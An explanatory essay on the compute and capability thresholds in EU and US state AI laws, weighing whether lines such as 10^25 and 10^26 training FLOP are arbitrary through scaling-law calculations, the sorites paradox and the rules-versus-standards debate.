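# Fixed compute and capability thresholds in AI law and the objection that they are arbitrary

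## Which lines does AI law draw, and who calls them arbitrary?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which the developer takes on legal duties that a developer just below it does not have. These may include testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents to a government office. The European Union sets a threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

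Legislators want these lines to cover the few most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that runs ChatGPT or Claude, without burdening everyone else who trains a model. They worry about what such a model might be able to do, such as help someone build a biological weapon. Those abilities are hard to measure, especially before the model exists, but the amount of computation used in training is a number that a developer knows roughly before training begins. Critics call the line arbitrary because a model slightly below it looks the same as a model slightly above it.

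### How to count the training of a model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The think tank Third Way compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*.

The laws set their compute thresholds as a total number of operations, not a speed, which journalists often get wrong. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press report of 2024, wrongly put the American threshold at 100 septillion (10^26) "calculations each second". A slow computer that runs for a year and a fast one that runs for a week reach the same threshold if they perform the same number of operations. One bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure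 Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also used a speed, 10^20 operations per second, but only to define the computing clusters it covered. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

A developer can estimate the training compute of a planned model with a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments of the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the network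 to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so it adds four operations. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N has to be the number in use.

Now take two models of the same design, each with 400 billion parameters. One developer trains the first on 4.1 trillion tokens:

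6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.1 × 10^12) = 9.84 × 10^24 FLOP

Another developer trains the second on 4.2 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^12) = 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP

The European threshold falls between them, at about 4.17 trillion tokens. The second model was trained on 2.4 percent more text than the first, and it would be surprising if any safety test could distinguish them. Both are far below the American thresholds, because a model of this size would need almost 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

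### The lines and the duties behind them

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government when they trained models above it. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the higher number had spread. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, from the law firm McDermott, notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls it the reference point for most state bills. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, counts three states that had enacted such laws by October 2026. A draft federal bill in the House also uses 10^26.

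| Law | Line (training compute) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose model: technical documentation, copyright policy | Non-binding guidance of July 2025 |
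| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Reports to the federal government | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Never law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
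| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days; further duties for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours; further duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers | First duties from January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 |

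In Europe both models of the pair lie far above 10^23, so both developers have the basic duties of providing technical documentation and a copyright policy. Only the second developer crosses 10^25. The European Commission's *Article 51* then presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. It may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The first developer could still face these heavier duties, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

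The lower European line has weaker legal standing because it appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, although the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the texts and shows that the figure rose tenfold, from 10^22 in the April draft to 10^23 in the final July version. The Commission also replaced the draft's language of a presumption with "an indicative criterion".

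California's *SB 53* (2025) classes a company as a "frontier developer" if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, including the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Developers with revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing those risks.

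The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this wording. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. All three statutes add the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those of the original training run, which creates its own difficulties.

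Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American line of 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between that line and the European one of 10^25. These counts are probably too low, because developers seldom publish their training compute and Epoch has to estimate it from outside. Even so, the tenfold gap between the two lines makes a large difference to who has to comply.

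### Capability thresholds

The main alternative is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, as shown by tests or expert judgement. One example would be the ability to give a novice working help with a biological weapon. The laws above already rely partly on capabilities. The legal category in the EU Act is high-impact capabilities, and exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The American statutes require large developers to define their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish how they assess them.

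### The critics and their words

The best-known attack came from Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against SB 1047. The Associated Press reported that on a podcast in the summer of 2024, he asked of the 10^26 flops threshold, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" He also objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do".

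No law in the table forbids training a model above a set threshold, so a company that needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer could perform them. Under the executive order then in force, it would have had to tell the government. SB 1047 would have required much more, and it would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban depended on the risk rather than the model's size. Horowitz's joke does contain a better point, which is that a count of operations doesn't show what a model is for or whether it will do harm. He did not use the word "arbitrary" in the remark; the reporter used it to summarize what critics thought of the thresholds.

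Researchers made the case more carefully. Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy, or easily measured stand-in, for risk. She called compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, granted that the metric's creators had acted in good faith. But he said it was already going out of date, because developers were getting more out of smaller models and widely used products could do harm while staying far below the threshold.

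Governor Gavin Newsom cited a similar worry when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passage of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he wrote that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security" about the state's control of the technology. Smaller, specialised models, he wrote, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Newsom feared that the line would miss dangerous models, which is nearly the opposite of Horowitz's fear that it would catch harmless ones. Newsom did not propose a better number either. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the condition that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, but it also leaves out small dangerous models.

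Some critics of SB 1047 argued that the bill would go out of date because nobody could update its threshold to include other metrics (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill's text partly supports this. From 2027, a state agency could have replaced the 10^26 figure with another amount of compute, but not with a different metric, and the $100 million condition would have changed only with inflation. A developer that reached dangerous capabilities for $50 million would therefore have remained outside the definition whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

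The criticism has continued after that bill. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that there is "no strong technical basis" for the definitions in current statutes. Part of her evidence is that no model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when the Biden administration adopted it. Epoch AI now projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the aim was to single out a few exceptional systems, a fixed number will stop doing so within a few years.

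### What the drafters concede

The people who wrote these laws have never claimed that the thresholds are much better than critics say. According to the Associated Press, they acknowledged that the numbers were an imperfect starting point. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047 and later SB 53, defended 10^26 in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz as "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He was claiming only that models below the line were safe enough to leave alone, not that models above it were dangerous, and he treated the figure as one that the state could adjust later. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, called the number "sort of the best thing we have". He agreed that thresholds do not capture exactly what their supporters want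 and considered that a legitimate criticism, but thought it a poor argument for doing nothing.

The legal texts contain the same admission. The European drafters wrote of an "initial threshold" in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They wrote that the figure should be adjusted over time as algorithms and hardware improve, and that benchmarks of what models can do should be added, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 51 lets the Commission make such changes without a new act of the European Parliament. By 2026, the 10^25 figure was in open dispute.

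California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. It can only recommend changes, so changing the definition takes another statute. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the concessions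 to the bill's opponents.

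## What exactly does the objection claim?

The word "arbitrary" covers three complaints about a compute threshold. The boundary objection is that two models just on either side of the line hardly differ. The placement objection is that no reason supports this level over a very different one, such as one ten times higher. The measure objection is that the number of operations is a poor guide to the harm that legislators want to prevent. Legislators could answer the placement objection by moving the line and the measure objection by measuring something else, but the boundary objection would apply wherever they drew the line.

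### The argument from like cases

Take the two models of 400 billion parameters again. Call the one just below the European line, with 4.1 trillion tokens, model A, and the one just above it, with 4.2 trillion, model B. The boundary objection then runs:

1. The law should treat like cases alike.
2. Models A and B are alike in every respect that matters to the law.
3. Therefore the law should treat models A and B alike.

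The EU Act does not, because only B's developer has the heavier duties. So the critic concludes that the Act is at fault.

The Act satisfies premise 1 in a weak sense, because officials apply the same test to every developer's model. The critic must mean that developers of models posing the same risk should have the same duties. Even that stronger claim doesn't support lighter regulation in particular, since the EU could treat the two models alike either by removing the duties on B's developer or by imposing them on A's.

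### How alike the two models are

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and a formula from 2022 gives an idea of how small the difference is. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team built on its findings:

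loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the training program looks at the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results. Lower is better. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size and training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the last one shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. For the two models the formula gives:

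Model A: 1.69 + 0.04616 + 0.12077 ≈ 1.8569

Model B: 1.69 + 0.04616 + 0.11995 ≈ 1.8561

The difference is 0.0008, or less than 0.05 percent. Model A gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 15.62 percent, and model B about 15.63 percent.

These figures are historical and are not a forecast for a real model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data and found that the published formula fitted it badly. The original team had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula gives about 1.9124 for model A and 1.9120 for model B. The largest models behind either formula had little more than 16 billion parameters, so models of 400 billion lie far outside the data. The 2022 paper warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating that far. *Predicting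 Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to small training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

None of this weakens premise 2 much. The critic's argument works whether the loss is 1.86 or 1.91, as long as the loss changes so gradually that 2.4 percent more text makes very little difference. The correction roughly halved the gap between A and B. Any smooth curve without a steep drop at 10^25 would support the premise equally well.

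### Sudden jumps in ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but legislators are worried about particular abilities, some of which might appear suddenly even while the loss falls smoothly. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues in 2022 identified tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved rapidly. They called such abilities emergent. Ganguli and colleagues argued in the same year that dangerous capabilities might also appear suddenly. If one appeared between 4.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens, premise 2 would be false, and the European threshold would mark a real difference.

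Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, and errors in different digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole number right rises from about 3 to 11 to 35 percent. The steady improvement looks like a jump because nine correct digits earn no credit. When Schaeffer's team used scores that allowed partial credit, some of the jumps disappeared.

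*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), however, cites studies that found sharp jumps even with continuous scores. It also describes experiments by Olsson and colleagues on 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, these models were poor at using earlier text to predict what came next. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a more ordinary explanation from some researchers, who attribute the apparent jumps to a predictable improvement in learning from examples in the prompt and to extra training in following instructions.

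Even if jumps are real, one would answer the boundary objection to the European line only if it fell in the narrow band between A and B and concerned an ability that matters for safety. The change that Olsson's team found would not qualify, because if it came at the same point in larger models, A and B would both pass through it in roughly the first thousandth of their training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Wei and colleagues themselves accepted that many abilities improve smoothly with scale. A jump in the right place would give legislators a reason to put the threshold there. Without one, premise 2 is about as secure as a claim about two hypothetical models can be.

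### From two models to a heap

Applying the argument repeatedly creates a problem. If A and B deserve the same treatment, so do B and a model trained with 2.4 percent more compute than B, and so on upwards without end. Philosophers call this form of reasoning the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates it with grains of wheat. One grain does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap either.

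The same thing happens with models. Hoffmann's team calculated that a model with 1 billion parameters makes the best use of its compute when trained on about 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP. By the standards of 2026 that is a tiny model, and hardly anyone would ask its developer for a report on catastrophic risk. So:

- A model trained with 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP should have no special duties.
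- If a model should have no special duties, neither should a model trained with 2.4 percent more compute.
- Therefore no model should have special duties, however much compute its developer used.

It takes 478 increases of 2.4 percent to take that small model past the European line, and another 97 to pass the American one. The argument works just as well in reverse. If the developer of the world's largest model should have safety duties, and a 2.4 percent reduction in compute never removes them, then a student training a model on a laptop should have them too.

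The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott made up a similar case about car tires, which Silk (2019) restates. A new tire is not bald, and a tire does not become bald by losing one molecule of rubber. So no tire ever becomes bald, and nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tires. Traffic codes avoid this problem by setting a minimum tread depth in millimetres, and it would be odd to blame the minimum depth for the difficulty. "More than 10^25 FLOP" is also precise, but the idea behind it, of a model powerful enough to need watching, is vague.

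Most philosophers who study vagueness think that the sorites contains a mistake, but disagree about what it is. Some hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can discover. Others hold that in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether the grains make a heap. Legislators don't have to take sides. Silk argues that the choice between such theories has fewer consequences for law than legal philosophers have supposed, and for a compute threshold it has hardly any. If models become dangerous at an exact number of operations that nobody can discover, legislators still have to choose a threshold without knowing that number.

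One flaw in the argument about models is that "differs too little to matter" does not carry over from step to step. X may differ too little from Y to matter, and Y too little from Z, while X and Z differ a great deal. On the 2022 formula, the loss falls from about 2.58 for the billion-parameter model to 1.86 for model B, and the typical probability of the correct next token roughly doubles, from 7.6 to 15.6 percent. Equal treatment does carry over, because if X has the same duties as Y, and Y the same as Z, then X has the same duties as Z. Requiring equal treatment for every pair of neighbouring models therefore means requiring it for models that are very different from each other.

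### Why the argument condemns every line

If regulators leave the billion-parameter model alone and impose duties on model B, then somewhere in the series there must be a first regulated model, and it differs from the unregulated model just before it by 2.4 percent. This is true wherever the line is, and it would still be true if officials decided every case individually without any number. A law that imposes duties on some models and not on others therefore cannot satisfy the boundary objection for every pair of neighbours. The only ways to avoid the problem are to regulate every model, to regulate none, or to increase the duties in small steps, as the legal scholar Adam Kolber has proposed for other areas of law.

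So the objection proves too much. It would rule out the voting age, because a person who turns 18 the day after an election is no less mature than one who turns 18 on the day itself. It would also rule out speed limits, because driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote to guide the state's legislators, notes that thresholds are widespread in nearly every field of policy. Being common doesn't make them all good, but an argument that applies equally to a sensible speed limit and a foolish one can't help anyone tell them apart. It also applies to every alternative threshold. Someone who rejects 10^25 because of models A and B would have to reject 10^26 because of a similar pair there.

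LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* describes a closely related mistake, the line-drawing fallacy, which is to argue that because nobody can draw a definite line between two kinds of thing, there is no real difference between them. Nobody can say exactly when day turns into night, but it is certainly day at two in the afternoon. A critic of the EU Act can say that 10^25 has nothing special about it without committing this fallacy, but commits it by concluding that there is therefore no good reason to treat the largest models differently from small ones.

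Ordinary speakers can use vague words without drawing exact lines, but lawmakers can't do the same. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, describe how speakers do it. Asked about 65 years and 65 years plus a day, a speaker will call both ages old. Asked about 65 years and 65 years minus a day, the same speaker will call both middle-aged. The classification of the 65-year-old changes with the comparison, and nobody minds, because neighbouring ages are so similar. The European Commission, by contrast, could not require a safety evaluation of model B when comparing it with a larger model and drop the requirement when comparing it with model A. Better wording would not remove this difficulty, which Diana Raffman's chapter *Vagueness in Law* (2016) traces to the mismatch between the sharp decisions a legal system requires and the seamless phenomena it has to deal with.

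Replacing the number with a standard, a test judged case by case such as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", would also leave a boundary. Timothy Endicott's book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that judges applying vague laws cannot always treat like cases alike. Faced with a series of nearly identical models, a judge would have to let one developer off and find against the next. The boundary would be harder to see in advance, and the developer who lost could make the same complaint as B's developer.

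Another option would be to treat borderline cases by degree, so that a model that is 60 percent of the way to being dangerous gets 60 percent of the duties. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, explain that courts seldom do this because they would have to rank the borderline cases, and most legal concepts have no such ranking. They take an example from Endicott. A thousand people scattered around Hyde Park in London are a borderline crowd, and so are six angry people shouting outside a government building. If a seventh person joins the six, they become more of a crowd than before, but still not clearly more of a crowd than the thousand in the park. Both number and density matter, but no formula combines them into a single scale.

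AI models seem hard to rank by how dangerous they are. One model might be good at planning biological experiments and another at breaking into computer networks, and it isn't obvious how to decide which is more dangerous, let alone by how much. Training compute appeals to legislators in large part because anyone can tell which of two totals is larger. But this ranks models only by compute, and whether compute is related to danger is a separate question, which the boundary objection doesn't address.

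The repeated argument does establish a more modest point, that the concept "a model powerful enough to need watching" has borderline cases. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, notes that philosophers often use sorites arguments just to show this about a concept. Borderline cases give legislators a reason not to pretend that danger starts at 10^25, and the drafters of the AI laws have mostly avoided doing so.

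### The placement objection

Even if a line has to go somewhere, that doesn't make every place equally good. The LibreTexts account of the fallacy adds that a definition of night that included one in the afternoon would be wrong. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, took a similar view of legal lines. A critic can therefore accept the whole reply to the boundary objection and still ask why the EU chose 10^25 when the American states chose 10^26.

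The choice matters to many more companies than A and B. In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the cost of a training run at about $100 million for the higher threshold and about $10 million for the lower one in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He thought that very few American companies had spent the larger sum on one run, while many companies had spent more than the smaller sum, including European ones such as Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law. If he was right, the drafters had not fully understood the effects of the threshold they chose.

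In its general form, this objection is that people draw lines without the necessary information. Adam Kolber's *Line Drawing in the Dark* gives the example of jurors who must decide whether a defendant's recklessness was extreme enough for murder, without knowing where earlier juries drew the line or what sentence will follow. Kolber objects that the jurors cannot tell whether the line they draw serves the law's goals, not that two defendants near the line are alike.

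Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems that thresholds are arbitrary, because people with different aims will set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI treaties, four of which would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range. The proposal for 10^24, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to stop the development of more powerful models. It therefore sets the limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. It also sets a lower threshold, for monitoring, at 10^22, because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Many people would reject the proposal's aim, but for those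 who accept it, these reasons support a limit of 10^24 and not 10^27.

There was also a reason of this kind for 10^26. According to ABC News, the drafters wanted to separate the best models of the time from a next generation that could be more powerful. Given that purpose, the fact that no existing model had crossed the threshold in 2023 counts in its favour, although Maldonado cites it as a point against. Once the next generation has arrived and become ordinary, this reason no longer applies and the threshold needs another justification.

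To prove the placement objection, a critic has to show that a substantially different level would serve the law's purpose at least as well, or that the drafters had no evidence connecting their level with that purpose. Asking why the line is at 10^25 and not at 1.1 × 10^25 only repeats the boundary objection. Defenders need a reason for the rough range, but not for the exact figure.

### The measure objection

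A perfectly placed compute threshold would still fail if compute had little to do with danger. Horowitz's question about curing cancer was a measure objection, since he feared that the line would cover models the law had no reason to reach. Newsom worried in his veto message that it would miss models the law ought to reach. Hooker's academic criticism of compute as a proxy is also a measure objection. Moving the EU's line to 10^26 would not satisfy these critics.

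Defenders of compute thresholds concede part of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, supports them as a filter for finding models that deserve further scrutiny, but acknowledges that training compute "is not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be". It adds that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed for an advanced model. Hoffmann's team had already shown that the way a developer uses a given amount of compute can greatly affect a model's performance. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, used as much training compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, but its developers trained it on about four times as much text. On a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. No compute threshold could have separated those two models, although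 they differed far more than A and B do.

Examples like this one do not prove the objection. Every proxy misclassifies some cases, and a person's age is a rather poor measure of political judgement. The critic has to show that compute misclassifies enough of the models the law is about to defeat the law's purpose. Two models with equal compute and different scores do not show that, because both might still be better than a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. The critic should also be able to name a better proxy that regulators could measure. The California report describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what anyone can measure.

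*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" in the literature on compute thresholds. Some researchers support them if legislators design them well, some want to avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk. The disagreement is largely about whether compute is a good measure of risk, and it would continue even if everyone accepted that any threshold has to fall between some pair of nearly identical models.

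### What remains of the boundary objection

B's developer still has a grievance. It has to pay for evaluations and incident reports, while A's developer, whose model is just as risky as far as anyone can tell, does not. This is unfair even though every line has the same effect. The economist David Friedman observes in *mapping problems* that people who turn a continuous quantity into a yes or a no end up treating everything below some arbitrary line as zero and everything above it as one, and feel uncomfortable about cases close to it. The discomfort seems justified. It is a reason to keep the difference in burden no larger than necessary, and perhaps to let a party just over the line show that it should not be there, as the EU Act does by letting developers contest the presumption.

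The grievance is more serious when more is at stake and when the party could not have avoided it. A person who turns 18 the day after an election misses the vote and could not have prevented that. B's developer chose how much text to train on. Leaving out 34 billion of the 4.2 trillion tokens, less than 1 percent, would have kept B below the European threshold, provided that the developer knew before training where the threshold was and how to count compute.

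## Does the need for legal certainty justify a line that could lie elsewhere?

The chance to stay below a threshold depends on legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to find out their duties before they act. A numerical threshold lets them do this. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the line could have been elsewhere, because any number within a sensible range gives developers more to plan around than a phrase like "unreasonable risk".

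Legal uncertainty harms both the people a law governs and the wider public. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that when laws are vague, the limits of people's freedom are vague too, and fear keeps them from doing things that the law may well allow. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what would happen if an AI law regulated "frontier models" without defining them. Some companies would do more than the law required out of caution, and others would break it by accident and be punished. The public would also suffer from more litigation and weaker protection. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* quotes Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, who likewise presented the guidelines of July 2025 as "providing legal certainty" so that companies could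 "innovate with confidence".

### Rules that misfire

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer examined the drawbacks of this kind of certainty in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). One of his examples is a restaurant that bans dogs because dogs annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about customers who shout. The owner could avoid both mistakes by deciding at the door who was likely to be a nuisance, but then nobody with a dog could tell before arriving whether they would get in. For Schauer, following a rule means applying it even where it fails to serve its purpose, because an official who applies it only where it makes sense is deciding by the purpose instead.

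Defenders of compute thresholds expect them to misclassify some models and accept those mistakes for the sake of legal certainty.

Schauer did not think that rules made the law fairer, because people who apply a rule ignore differences they would notice in a fuller inquiry. Legislators who choose a precise number also give up some equal treatment in exchange for predictability, as with models A and B.

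The EU Act is a little less predictable than a fixed threshold alone would be, since B's developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate model A. *Legal Considerations* points out that exceeding 10^25 is sufficient but not necessary to bring a model into the European category, whereas exceeding the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order was both. A's developer therefore can't be sure of escaping the heavier duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, though, a designated developer has those duties only from the moment it learns of the decision, so it can't find out afterwards that it has been breaking the law for a year. B's developer, by contrast, remains subject to the duties while the Commission considers its challenge.

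### Few large models, many people who need to know

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argues that a rule, such as a numerical threshold, takes more work to write than a standard because legislators have to decide in advance what the law requires. A standard leaves much of that decision to a court after someone has acted, so it takes more work to use, since everyone who wants to obey it has to predict the ruling. Rules therefore take less work overall when the same question comes up often, and standards when it comes up rarely and in very different forms.

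A simplified version of the comparison looks like this. Suppose that a number costs regulators F more to work out than a standard, and that its misclassifications do m more harm than those of case-by-case decisions. If n developers need to know whether the law covers them, and the number saves each of them s in legal advice and testing, then the number is worth having when:

n × s > F + m

A case-by-case standard seems at first to suit AI better than a fixed threshold, because few models appear to be involved. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, few enough for a regulator to examine individually.

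A count of those affected by the threshold should include everyone who has to ask whether the heavier duties apply to them, and for most of them the answer is no. Hugging Face alone hosted more than a million models at the time, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. With a threshold of 10^25, nearly everyone who uploads a model can see at once that they are exempt from those duties. The European Commission similarly wanted the conditions for its lower line of 10^23 to be "simple to check", to limit the burden on the many people who have to find out whether they count as providers of general-purpose models.

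Kaplow's analysis also explains why the AI laws combine rules and standards. The EU Act uses a number to decide who has the heavier duties, but most of those duties are standards. B's developer must mitigate systemic risks and provide an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, and the Act doesn't define "adequate" with a number. The threshold therefore gives the developer much more certainty about whether it has these duties than about what they require.

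### What a developer can know before training

B's developer chooses both figures in the compute estimate, parameters and tokens. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, the long initial stage of training on general data, that a model will exceed the threshold. They had little public information and reasoned mainly from the fact that companies plan large purchases of computing time. The Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the pre-training run starts. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks if the result is above 10^25, and otherwise keep tracking the total.

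By contrast, SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. To know before training whether it could release a model, a developer would have had to predict what the model would be able to do, how people might misuse it, how well the safeguards would work and how much remaining risk a court would tolerate. None of these is a figure the developer could choose. In the United States, a law can even be unconstitutional if it is too vague for people to know what it requires.

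Legislators gave up flexibility for a fixed number when they amended the bill. According to *Legal Considerations*, the version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained using 10^26 operations in 2024. This provision was meant to keep the threshold from becoming obsolete as training methods improved. After industry objections and a series of amendments, the final bill replaced it with the $100 million cost condition. Developers could calculate cost much more easily than they could forecast performance, but the bill would no longer have covered a capable model trained with little compute.

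Lawyers who object to compute thresholds may still want the law to set a numerical threshold. In *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article for the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that "a multi-part qualitative test" would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They also object that any law based on FLOPs will cover some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. These positions are compatible because their objection is to what the law measures. Schauer, however, would expect any rule to produce the same kinds of errors.

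They also fear that developers might stop training just below the threshold and release models that make more errors than they would have with more training. They give no example of a developer doing so. If this happened, it would be a drawback of legal certainty, because developers can stop just below a threshold only if they know where it is.

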